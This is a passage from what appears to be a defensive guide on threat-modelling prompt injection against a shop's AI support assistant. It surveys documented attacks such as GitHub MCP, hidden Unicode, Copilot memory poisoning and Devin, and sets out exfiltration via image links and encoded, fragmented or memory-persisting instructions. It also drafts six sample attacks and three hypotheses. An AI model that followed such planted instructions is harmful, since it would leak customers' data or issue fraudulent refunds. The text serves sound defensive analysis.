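All five pairs for help articles can be removed, because the two employees who write the articles can already issue refunds, change orders and take every other action on the list from the staff screen.

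Reading an order exposes data only if the data then leaves the shop, so the team can drop five more pairs. The "send e-mail" pairs cover the theft of order data, provided the team assumes that an e-mail could contain any order the assistant can read. The web form is different because the assistant's answer appears on the page, where a visitor could see a stranger's order without the assistant sending an e-mail. Teams can easily miss this route because an on-screen answer isn't a tool and so isn't in the list of actions.

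The team can rank the remaining 25 pairs by asking two questions. Can a stranger get text into the channel without placing an order or having a connection to the courier? Can the action directly cause a loss that the shop cannot reverse? In the table, 1 means yes to both, 2 means yes to one, 3 means no to both, and a dash marks a pair the team struck out.

| Channel | Read an order | Change an address | Refund | Send e-mail | Write a note |
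|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail body | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attachment | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Web form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Order-record field | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Help article | – | – | – | – | – |
| Customer notes | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Courier's reply | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The thirteen highest-ranked pairs involve only four actions. A limit on an action covers its whole column, whereas a filter on e-mail bodies covers at most one row. The team should list attachments separately from e-mail bodies, even though the same people can send both, because the filter may not cover attachments.

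The ranking scores each pair separately, so it understates the risk of "write a note". Saving a note does no harm at the time, but if the note contains a stranger's instruction, the assistant can read it during a later task and issue a refund. For each pair in the "write a note" column, the team should therefore also check the row for customer notes, which shows what the assistant can do after reading one.

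The reason for each dash belongs in the threat model's list of assumptions. If the shop starts copying suppliers' product descriptions into its help articles, suppliers can write to that channel, and all five pairs need to be reviewed again.

### How much authority vendors give each channel

Companies that develop models train them to obey instructions in some parts of the input and to treat the rest as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines six levels in its October 2025 version:

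- **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override.
- **System:** rules from OpenAI that can vary from product to product.
- **Developer:** instructions from the company that builds the application, in this case the shop.
- **User:** instructions from the person using it.
- **Guideline:** defaults that the context can override.
- **No authority:** tool replies, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages.

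A model should ignore instructions in text without authority unless a higher-level instruction tells it to follow them.

The level depends partly on how the shop's programmers assemble the input. In OpenAI's format, the user's part of the conversation holds what people type but also serves as a "catch-all for data", and unquoted text there counts as an instruction from the user. If a programmer pastes a customer's e-mail into that part without marking it, the e-mail has a user's authority, whereas it would have none as a tool reply. The team should therefore note in its list of channels which part of the input carries each one. It can check this in the code, and a mistake is usually easy to correct.

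Anthropic trains its models with a different document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It describes three "principals" (Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and end users) instead of levels for messages.

Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one scale. It places the operator above the user and gives no authority to retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool replies or memories that the software extracts automatically. Vendors disagree about whether the model's own earlier messages get little authority or none. This could affect the shop if a customer gets the assistant to state a false refund rule and refers back to it later in a long conversation. Tool descriptions rank high when the operator supplies them, but they are untrusted by default when they arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting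 models to outside tools. Damianakis and Psounis warn that their tiers are not a standard.

The column that records who can write to each channel is still needed, because these tiers don't capture that. A help article has no authority even though trusted staff wrote it, and the web form has a user's authority even though anyone can fill it in. The tiers also describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow its specification.

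### Treating the model as an attacker

A more cautious approach is to plan for a model that ignores the tiers altogether. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) proposed this under the name Models-As-Threat-Actors. In the article's example, both the model and the public-facing software can call an internal interface to protected data. nccdavid treats the model as a potential attacker, although a team might draw it among the trusted components because the company operates it. On this approach, designers should deny the model anything they would not give to an attacker and should validate its output.

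The analysis works through four scenarios, which become questions for the shop's team:

- Can the assistant reach data or functions that the customer could not reach directly? It can read every order.
- Can one customer's text change what the assistant does for another? It can if the text gets into the other customer's notes.
- Can outsiders add text to the training data? The shop doesn't train a model, but its provider might train on customers' conversations.
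- What valuable things can the assistant reach or reveal? The answer includes the tools, any passwords in its instructions and the processing time the shop pays for.

On the diagram, the team draws the assistant as a source of attacks, with an arrow to every tool. It treats the internal functions behind those tools as if they were public, which is another reason to put the permission checks in those functions, as GTKlondike advised. The team also marks every store that passes text from one customer to another, a situation nccdavid calls a "persistent world".

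Another threat arises when software joins separate fields into one text. Suppose the shop puts the order number, the refund status and the buyer's delivery instructions on separate lines. A buyer could format the instructions to look like an additional line with a different refund status, and the model might accept the false value. nccdavid calls this parameter smuggling and notes that removing special characters may not prevent it, because a model interprets text loosely. An ordinary diagram shows the order record as a single box inside the shop, which hides that a buyer wrote part of it.

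The method's most demanding rule is to give the model no more access than the end user has. This is easy to apply when a customer has logged in. But someone who sends an e-mail has not proved who they are, so an assistant answering that e-mail should not be able to open any order. The shop would have to ask customers to log in before it could discuss a late parcel. nccdavid accepts that the safest design, in which a model only receives text and returns an answer, has limited uses.

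The article also describes a compromise that uses two models. One takes requests from the user and can call tools, while the other handles untrusted text and cannot call them. When an answer needs a summary of product reviews, the model with the tools leaves a placeholder, the other model writes the summary, and ordinary code inserts it, so the model with the tools never reads the reviews. The shop could show customers the courier's remarks in the same way, which would remove a row from the map. This wouldn't work for the customer's own e-mail, because the assistant has to understand the request to act on it.

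### Willison's combination and Meta's Rule of Two

A team can check a design against two short rules before it completes the full map. The first comes from Willison (2025), who warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place an instruction in the content and have the agent send the data. The shop's assistant has all three, since it reads orders, receives strangers' e-mails and can write to any address.

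Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen information out, not just e-mail, including the request made when an image loads or a user clicks a link. Suppose the shop's chat window displays images from any website. The assistant could then leak an order by including an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the customer's details. The customer's browser would send those details to the server when it requested the image.

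The combination is a good test for data theft, but an attacker can divert a parcel or trigger refunds without any data leaving the shop. Willison acknowledged this gap five months later, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), and welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections:

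- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session, without starting a new one with a fresh context, should not operate autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an e-mail assistant that a spam message could direct to forward the user's inbox. The designers can let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from private data (removing B), or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C).

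The shop can't restrict the assistant to trusted senders, because its customers are strangers. Without order data, the assistant couldn't answer most questions. The remaining option is to limit what the assistant can do, and a person would have to approve each refund and address change unless the shop found another reliable check. The rule does cover the diverted parcel, which Willison's combination does not.

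The rule also lets some harms through. In a correction posted as simonw in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe. An assistant with no access to orders could still send fraudulent e-mails in the shop's name. Meta also says that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Approval might not stop the double refund either, because two employees could each see a valid claim and approve it.

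Meta's rule applies "within a session", which leaves a gap when the assistant stores notes. In one session, the assistant reads a stranger's e-mail and saves a note. In another, with a fresh context, it reads the note and pays a refund. If the team counts the notes as the shop's own data, both sessions appear to comply, yet the stranger's text has reached the payment tool. Meta does not specify whether saving a note counts as changing state, but the first session would be allowed either way, because the rule lets a session both read untrusted text and change state. To close the gap, the team has to count the notes as untrustworthy input whenever the assistant reads them.

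Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session if the change blocks the attacker's path. In its example, an agent browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access.

### Channels that teams overlook

A map helps defend only against text the team knows the model reads. When someone mentions a link, many assistants automatically fetch the page to show its title and a short description. The user may never see the fetched text, and the developers may think of the preview as part of the display and so may leave it off the map.

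In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent with automatic previews and a tool for web requests, put a made-up secret into its context and asked it to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared (the title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

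The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 attack runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the attack, so a team that checked only those answers would have missed nearly all of the attacks. Asking for the secret whole worked in 238 of 240 runs, and asking for it in pieces worked in 185 of 240, presumably because the longer instructions were harder for the model to follow.

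The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the markers | 56.7% |
| List of permitted web domains | 0% |

With the list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to contact the server in every run, but ordinary code blocked the request. The same block would probably work for other agents, because it did not depend on the model. An attacker might still get around the list by taking over a permitted site or using one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

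The 88.1% figure is much weaker evidence about deployed products. Lan and colleagues used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, gave it minimal instructions and put the secret directly in its context. They acknowledge that this favoured the attacker, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because their attacks were simple. Both points are reasonable, so the rate in a real product could be higher or lower. For secrets sent in pieces, they also report a higher chance of a leak in the first request (26.3%) than in the first three together (15.8%), which is impossible under their own definition. The count of 423 does not depend on those figures.

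If the shop's chat window previews links, the map needs an eighth channel, which anyone with a website can write to, and a sixth action, fetching a web address. This raises the number of channel-action pairs from 35 to 48, even though nobody meant to give the assistant a new tool.

Tool descriptions, which a model needs to determine when and how to call each tool, are just as easy to overlook because teams tend to regard them as part of the program. But if the courier supplies its tracking tool through MCP, the courier writes the description and may be able to change it after the shop has reviewed it. The map of seven channels includes the courier's replies but not this description.

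To find such channels, the team can record the model's complete input during a few real tasks and identify who could have written each passage. The team marks any passage of unknown origin as untrusted on the map until someone traces its source.

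## Working out indirect injections nobody has reported

The shop's map pairs the courier's reply with the address tool, but it doesn't describe the instruction that might connect them. That instruction could be visible or hidden, take effect immediately or only when a customer asks for something, and divert one parcel or every later one. Each of these differences can determine whether a particular control works.

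A team can anticipate unreported indirect injections by describing known ones with a fixed set of properties and then looking for combinations that no report contains. For example, if one reported injection hid its instruction from people and another waited for a condition to be met, a hidden instruction that waits for a condition is worth considering even if nobody has reported one. The team removes the combinations that cannot occur in its system and writes down others as hypotheses to test.

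The choice of properties matters because varying only the wording would produce new instances of a class the team already knows. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes a property only if no other property on the list already expresses it and changing it affects which defences work, what they have to observe or what they assume.

They also consider the user's task and the system that receives the injection when classifying it. If a document tells the reader to send a report to a certain address, that sentence is ordinary content for an agent asked to summarise the document, but a legitimate command for one asked to carry out its instructions. In the shop, the team therefore has to state what the customer is entitled to ask for, such as a refund for a broken lamp, before it can classify anything as an attack.

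### Nine properties of an injection

Chang and colleagues use nine properties, which they call dimensions, each with two values. In this table, the elaborate value usually takes the attacker more work or requires the system to have a certain feature.

| Dimension | Basic value | Elaborate value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted | The system treats the source as trusted |
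| Fragmentation | The instruction is in one piece | It is in several pieces |
| Visibility | A person checking the material can see it | It is hidden from that person |
| Readability | That person could understand it directly | They would have to decode or translate it |
| Condition | It applies unconditionally | It applies only if something happens |
| Agent state | It asks for a one-off effect | It asks for a lasting change to what the agent keeps |
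| Topic | It has nothing to do with the user's task | It interferes with the task itself |
| Effect | It changes which actions the agent takes | It changes only the content of expected actions or answers |
| Original task | It disrupts the user's task | It lets the agent complete the task correctly |

Source, visibility and agent state depend on how the shop built its system. Suppose the software blocks refunds whenever an e-mail has influenced the request, but exempts the customer notes because it treats them as the shop's own records. If a stranger's text reaches the notes, it is trusted and the restriction doesn't apply. An instruction could also be hidden in a comment in an e-mail's code, which the assistant reads but the mail program doesn't display. An employee who approves replies after looking at the e-mail on screen would miss it. An instruction could make a lasting change by telling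 the assistant to save a rule in the notes. Deleting the e-mail afterwards wouldn't remove the rule, so a filter that cleans the inbox wouldn't be enough.

Fragmentation, readability and condition concern how the attacker writes the instruction. If half of the instruction is in an e-mail and half in the attachment, a scanner that checks each file separately may find two harmless texts. If the attacker encodes the instruction, a filter trained on plain English may miss it while the assistant can still read it, though a filter can also reject anything it cannot read. A conditional instruction might apply only if the customer asks for a refund. Some defences give the agent a test task with a known answer and check whether suspicious text changes that answer. Text containing this conditional instruction would pass, because the test task doesn't ask for a refund.

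The other three dimensions compare the attack with the user's task. Suppose a customer asks the shop to send a parcel to a new address. An off-topic injection might tell the assistant to refund someone else's order, which the software can prevent by allowing only the tools that an address change requires. An on-topic injection might replace the new address with the attacker's, and that restriction would not stop it. This second injection also changes only content. The assistant calls the expected tool with the wrong address, so a check on tool names finds nothing unusual. An injection that preserves the task would let the assistant save the right address but also make it e-mail the order details to a stranger. Checking only that the customer got what they asked for would miss the e-mail.

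The dimensions partly depend on each other. An attacker can use a condition to keep an injection on topic, such as by applying it only to questions about refunds. Some pairs of values defeat more controls together than either value does alone. For example, an injection that changes only content and preserves the task can pass checks on both actions and the result, as when it adds an image link containing the customer's address to a correct reply.

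An elaborate value isn't always harder to detect. Staff can't see a comment in an e-mail's code, for example, but a detector that reads the full code can find it.

### How six documented attacks differ

Chang and colleagues classified six attacks that security researchers had demonstrated against real products:

- **GitHub MCP:** A user asked an agent to deal with a problem report in a public code project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Text in the report led the agent to copy information from the user's private projects into the public one.
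- **Hidden Unicode:** An attacker added invisible characters to a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. When a user ran the skill in Anthropic's Claude, the characters directed it to run the attacker's command.
- **Terminal DNS:** A spreadsheet cell contained an instruction that applied if the user asked about a particular customer. The model put data from other rows into its answer as a control code. The macOS Terminal program interpreted the code and sent out the data while looking up an internet address.
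- **Claude Computer Use:** A user asked Claude to follow the set-up steps in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command written plainly, but it decoded and ran an encoded version.
- **Copilot memory:** A document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it correctly and ask whether the summary had helped. Either answer caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations.
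- **Devin:** One web page led Devin, a coding agent, to make its files available on a local server and open another page. That page led it to expose the server to the internet.

| Dimension | GitHub MCP | Hidden Unicode | Terminal DNS | Claude Computer Use | Copilot memory | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One | One | One | One | One | Several |
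| Visibility | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Readability | Plain | Plain | Plain | Encoded | Plain | Plain |
| Condition | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent state | One-off | One-off | One-off | One-off | Lasting | One-off |
| Topic | On | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Effect | Actions | Actions | Content | Actions | Content | Actions |
| Original task | Preserved | Disrupted | Disrupted | Preserved | Preserved | Disrupted |

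The GitHub and Claude Computer Use attacks involved different products and kinds of file, but they differ on only one dimension, readability. The Hidden Unicode and Copilot attacks differ on six dimensions. A defence that prevented the Hidden Unicode attack by showing staff the invisible characters would have done little against the Copilot attack, because its instruction was already visible.

The table is a poor guide to how common each value is. Chang and colleagues picked these cases because they differ from one another, and one researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported four of the six.

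### Counting the combinations

With two choices on each of nine dimensions, the number of complete descriptions, or configurations, is

2⁹ = 512

The shop's team can reduce the 512 possible configurations by ruling out values that its system cannot produce. If the assistant kept nothing between tasks and read only text that staff can also see, lasting changes and hidden instructions would be impossible. Seven dimensions would still vary, leaving 2⁷ = 128 configurations. If the system also treated no source as trusted, 64 would remain. The actual assistant keeps notes, reads e-mails with hidden code and treats its help articles as trusted, so all 512 remain possible.

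Chang and colleagues wrote an example of every configuration for a single e-mail assistant, which suggests that no combination is self-contradictory. The examples describe what the attacker intends, not attacks that succeeded, and some assume that the assistant has features such as a lasting memory.

Few teams could examine 512 attacks, so it helps to consider pairs of values, such as "hidden" with "conditional". There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine dimensions, and each choice gives four pairs of values:

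36 × 4 = 144

Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes pairwise testing, in which every possible pair of parameter values appears in at least one test. This works well when most faults come from one setting or a combination of two.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues point out in a paper on measuring coverage that any existing collection of tests already covers some of the combinations. The same is true of documented attacks. The six attacks in the table above cover 108 of the 144 pairs, or 75%, but only 10 of the 36 pairs of elaborate values. For instance, none of them combines an instruction split into several pieces with a lasting change, or an on-topic instruction with an effect on content alone.

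A missing pair does not prove that the attack is unreported. The tests by Wang and colleagues include on-topic attacks that change only content, and Chang and colleagues found pairs that were also missing from the nine test collections they examined. The team should search for reports before calling a combination new, but an attack that is new only to the team still belongs in the threat model.

### Six cases that cover every pair

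A covering array is a table of test cases in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once. For pairs of values on nine two-valued dimensions, six cases are enough:

| Dimension | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One | Several | One | One | Several | Several |
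| Visibility | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Readability | Plain | Plain | Encoded | Plain | Encoded | Encoded |
| Condition | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent state | One-off | Lasting | One-off | Lasting | One-off | Lasting |
| Topic | Off | On | Off | On | On | Off |
| Effect | Actions | Content | Content | Actions | Actions | Content |
| Original task | Disrupted | Disrupted | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Disrupted |

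This table covers all 144 pairs. Each dimension has its elaborate value in exactly three of cases 2 to 6, and no two dimensions have it in the same three. For any two dimensions, these groups of three must overlap because they are drawn from only five cases, so at least one case has both elaborate values. The groups also differ, so each contains a case that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed pairs. Case 1 has both basic values, so all four pairs appear for each of the 36 choices of two dimensions.

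Five cases would not be enough. According to *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011), Rényi, Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer solved this problem completely for pairs of two-valued properties. The largest number of dimensions that *m* cases can cover is

C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Five cases can cover at most C(4, 1) = 4 dimensions, and six can cover C(5, 2) = 10.

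The team then turns each column into an attack on its own system. For the shop, the six cases could be:

1. An e-mail about a late parcel tells the assistant to ignore the question and refund an unrelated order.
2. Two customer notes, each containing half of the instruction, tell the assistant to save a rule. If the customer asks about the refund deadline, it should give the wrong date.
3. An encoded comment in the code of a help article tells the assistant to answer correctly but add an unrelated advertisement if the customer writes in German.
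4. A customer asks how to return a lamp. A comment in the code of the help article tells the assistant to explain the process, pay the refund immediately and save a rule to do the same in future.
5. An e-mail and its attachment each show half of an encoded instruction. It tells the assistant to answer the question about a parcel and also refund the order if the parcel is late.
6. Data hidden in two attachments forms an encoded instruction to reply with an advertisement instead of an answer, and to save this as a rule.

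Cases 3 and 4 require someone who can edit a help article, such as an intruder using an employee's account. The team removed help articles from its map because it assumed that only two trusted employees write them, so the exercise also tests that assumption.

Some pairs may be impossible in a particular system. For example, if every trusted source contained only visible text, "trusted" and "hidden" could not occur together. Deleting cases 3 and 4 would remove that pair but also lose other pairs that only those cases cover. The team should instead replace each with two versions, one trusted and visible and the other untrusted and hidden, which makes eight cases in total and keeps every possible pair. Mathematicians study the general problem under the name "forbidden edges", as in *Non-uniform covering array with symmetric forbidden edge constraints* (2019).

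Covering every pair still leaves many combinations of three values untested, and some injection attacks depend on three properties at once. Chang and colleagues give the example of a defence that limits what untrusted text can influence, which may fail if the text is untrusted, contains an instruction to make a lasting change and takes effect only when a condition is met, because the system can later treat the saved rule as trusted guidance. Nine dimensions with two values each have 672 combinations of three values. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a table of 13 tests that covers all combinations of three for ten two-valued parameters, and removing one column adapts it to nine. The shop's team could start with six cases and move to 13 if it has time.

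### Six ways an instruction influences the model

The nine dimensions do little to explain why a model would follow an instruction. An e-mail that imitates a tool reply and one that claims a medical emergency could have the same value on every dimension. Marking tool replies more clearly might stop the imitation from working, but it wouldn't make the claimed emergency less believable.

Damianakis and Psounis provide the missing description. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, keeps the attacker's request fixed and asks which other parts of the text an attacker can change to make a model comply. It identifies six mechanisms:

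- **Instruction manipulation** changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or presenting the request as a step in the user's task.
- **Structural spoofing** makes the text look as if it came from a trusted part of the system.
- **Obfuscation** changes the form of the text but keeps its meaning, for example by encoding or translating it.
- **Social engineering** gives a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority.
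- **Scenario framing** tells the model that it is in a different situation or role, such as a simulation.
- **Output coercion** restricts the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

One attack can use several techniques. The false staff notice sent to the shop is structural spoofing if its layout imitates a system message, and social engineering if it claims in ordinary prose to come from technical staff. If it does both, the team should test the whole notice and each part separately, because a control may stop only one of the parts.

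Writing each of the six covering cases with each mechanism would produce 36 attacks, though some would repeat each other because obfuscation overlaps with the readability dimension. The team could also combine mechanisms, and there are 41 ways to use one, two or three of the six. Damianakis and Psounis found that none of the 13 disclosed incidents they examined needed more than three. Three is therefore a reasonable limit at first, although 13 incidents are too few to show that future attacks will stay within it.

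By design, PIAtlas does not classify instructions by how they arrive, so it puts words in a photograph or recording in the same class as the same words in an e-mail. The team needs a different list to remember routes such as photographs and recordings.

### Seven components of an injection

In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) divides an injection into seven components, as a security engineer might take apart malware. In the example below, an attacker tries to get another customer's address from the shop.

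| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Brings the instruction in believable material | A complaint about a broken lamp |
| Delivery vector | Gets the material to the model, directly from the user or indirectly | The assistant reads the shop's inbox |
| Concealment | Hides the instruction from people or filters | White text on a white background |
| Context-break | Makes new instructions seem to begin | A false end to the complaint |
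| Privilege escalation | Gets around the model's refusals or misuses permissions it already has | A false claim that the shop ordered an audit |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants | Find another customer's address |
| Return channel | Brings the result to the attacker, if needed | The assistant's reply by e-mail |

An attack doesn't need all seven. For example, an attack that diverts a parcel needs no return channel because the attacker receives the parcel, and an attack that uses a plain instruction may involve no concealment.

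A team can keep most components fixed and replace one at a time. McHugh does this with a malware prototype that Check Point Research described in June 2025. The prototype contained an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report that it was harmless. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tested, but McHugh proposes variants with other effects, such as suppressing an alert or rewriting an analyst's findings. The shop could face a similar attack if it used a model to flag suspicious refund claims, since a claim might contain an instruction to mark it as genuine.

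Changing the return channel also produces attacks that the nine dimensions do not distinguish. An attack that leaks data through an image can have the same nine values as one that leaks it through a link, but blocking external images would stop only the first.

The payload can contain several goals for the assistant to pursue in order. An attacker might first have the assistant find an order number and then use it to request a refund. A team that examines one action at a time could miss this attack, because looking up the order is harmless until the assistant uses the number to request the refund.

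McHugh also records the channel by which the carrier arrives, including images and audio as well as e-mail and web pages. This prompts the shop to ask whether customers can send photographs of damaged goods or leave voice messages. A filter that inspects only text would not examine either. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on injection attacks, three of which used images containing instructions that an agent could read but people would not notice.

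The carrier also has to reach the model. An instruction in a help article has no effect until a customer asks a question that makes the assistant retrieve the article. For each hypothesis, the team should write down which ordinary task would lead the assistant to read the carrier.

McHugh's model only describes attacks. His paper does not measure whether certain components make an attack more likely to succeed, and he leaves that to later work. The team can use the model as a reminder of what to consider, especially the return channel and the route into the system.

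Chang and colleagues suggest that the type of carrier and the spread of an injection between agents could become additional dimensions. If the shop gave each two values, the number of configurations would rise from 512 to 2,048 and the number of pairs from 144 to 220. By the formula above, seven cases would cover every pair, only one more than without the two additions.

### Injection between agents

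Suppose the shop divides the assistant's work between two agents. One reads e-mails and summarises the customer's request, and the other receives the summary and pays refunds. A stranger can no longer write directly to the refund agent, but an instruction in an e-mail could affect the summary. The refund agent would then receive the attacker's request from an apparently reliable source, and the scanner on the inbox would not inspect the summary passed between the agents.

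*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this kind of attack on six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the others, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers listed 14 ways to attack the system, tried each 50 times, and then added four architectural defences.

| Category | Methods tested | Success with only standing instructions as protection | Success with all four defences |
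|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Overriding instructions, posing as the system, changing the task | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool replies | Poisoned documents, software replies, changed data formats, poisoned tool descriptions | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned answers, overlong messages, imitation of system messages, requests to the wrong agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Attacks through the coordinator | Misdirected tasks, corrupted combined results, preventing the system from stopping | 28% | 3.4% |

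The defences were signatures and records of origin on messages, checks on everything entering or leaving an agent, tool permissions limited by role, and monitoring for unusual communication. Limiting permissions stopped every observed attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role, but attacks sent through messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. The shop would have the same problem, because the refund agent needs its refund tool to do its job.

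Signatures appeared to work much better, reducing that rate from 31% to 2.8%. But a signature shows which agent sent a message, not whose text influenced it. If an e-mail misleads the shop's reading agent, that agent will still sign its summary. Paul and Nandy say the rate fell because injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but this doesn't account for an agent that signs its own corrupted message. The record of origin could help if the refund agent received less authority whenever a stranger's e-mail had contributed to the request. The shop should test that rule before relying on the 2.8%.

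Paul and Nandy report that the combined defences reduced the attacks' overall success rate to 4.2%, but the rates in their four categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of methods. They tested a fixed set of attacks on models that developers have since replaced. The experiment is a good reason to include messages between agents in a threat model, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often the shop's own agents would fail.

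An injection can also spread to other companies. If the shop's assistant copied an injected instruction into an e-mail to the courier, and an agent at the courier read that e-mail, the shop would have passed the injection on. Paul and Nandy cite earlier work by Lee and Tiwari in which malicious instructions copied themselves from one agent to another like a computer virus. The shop's diagram should therefore show which outside agents may read what its assistant writes.

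### Three hypotheses for the shop

A useful hypothesis is specific enough to test. It names the carrier, the condition under which the attack takes effect, the effect, and the control that the team expects to fail. The shop's team could write these three:

1. **A driver's remark replaces a customer's new address.** The carrier is a free-text remark in the courier's reply, written by a dishonest driver. The condition is that the customer asks to redirect the parcel. The assistant calls the address tool as expected but saves the address from the remark. The team expects the list of tools permitted for each task to fail, because an address change requires this tool. The attack is on topic and changes only content, a pair that none of the six documented cases contains.

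2. **Two harmless-looking e-mails become a refund rule.** The carriers are two e-mails sent a week apart, which the assistant summarises in the sender's customer notes. The condition is that the sender later asks for a refund. Together, the notes tell the assistant to pay up to €100 without looking up the order. The team expects the e-mail scanner to fail because it checks each message separately, and the restriction on untrusted text to fail because it exempts notes. This attack combines several pieces with a condition and a lasting change.

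3. **A photograph of a broken lamp carries an instruction to the courier's agent.** This assumes that the assistant can read photographs and that the courier handles damage claims with its own agent. The carrier is the photograph, which contains text that staff are unlikely to notice. The condition is that the assistant reports the damage to the courier. The assistant copies the instruction into its report, and the courier's agent pays compensation to the attacker. The team expects the shop's attachment scanner to fail because it inspects only text. It also expects the courier's check on the sender to fail, because the e-mail really does come from the shop.

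## Finding attacks that use only permitted operations

The three hypotheses all depend on text that misleads a model. Logic attacks, such as the double refund, do not.

Such logic attacks work because software usually checks each call on its own, while the harm often comes from a combination of calls or depends on who requested them. The refund function can confirm that €90 is less than €100. But checking the amount doesn't establish whether the shop has already refunded the order, whether the broken lamp has been returned, or whether the person asking ever bought one. Unless other code looks up those facts, the software treats a fraudulent refund like a proper one. The team has to work out which facts make each operation legitimate, then find the code that checks them.

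### Hardy's confused deputy

Software often fails to confirm whose authority a program is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission to write to the file, but not the user's.

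Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but users had good reasons to request such writes. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In his account, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen when a team connects a model to an old function. The shop's refund function may have been safe for years because only trained employees could call it.

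Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

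*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways an agent differs from the compiler. Its decisions depend on prompts and vary by chance, its authority passes through several people and programs, and the harmful request can arrive inside a document rather than as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user authorised only reading. The payment service identifies the finance agent by its valid credential and accepts the call, which carries no record that an e-mail prompted it.

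### The takeover of Instagram accounts

In 2026 a missing check let strangers take over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. Instagram's owner, Meta (2026), had announced the worldwide release of its AI support assistant in March. It said the assistant could reset passwords and change privacy and profile settings on Facebook, and would later do the same on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

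Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a flaw in a tool that e-mailed password-reset links to people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. The software did not properly check that the address a person gave was the one on the account, so it sent links to unrelated addresses. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

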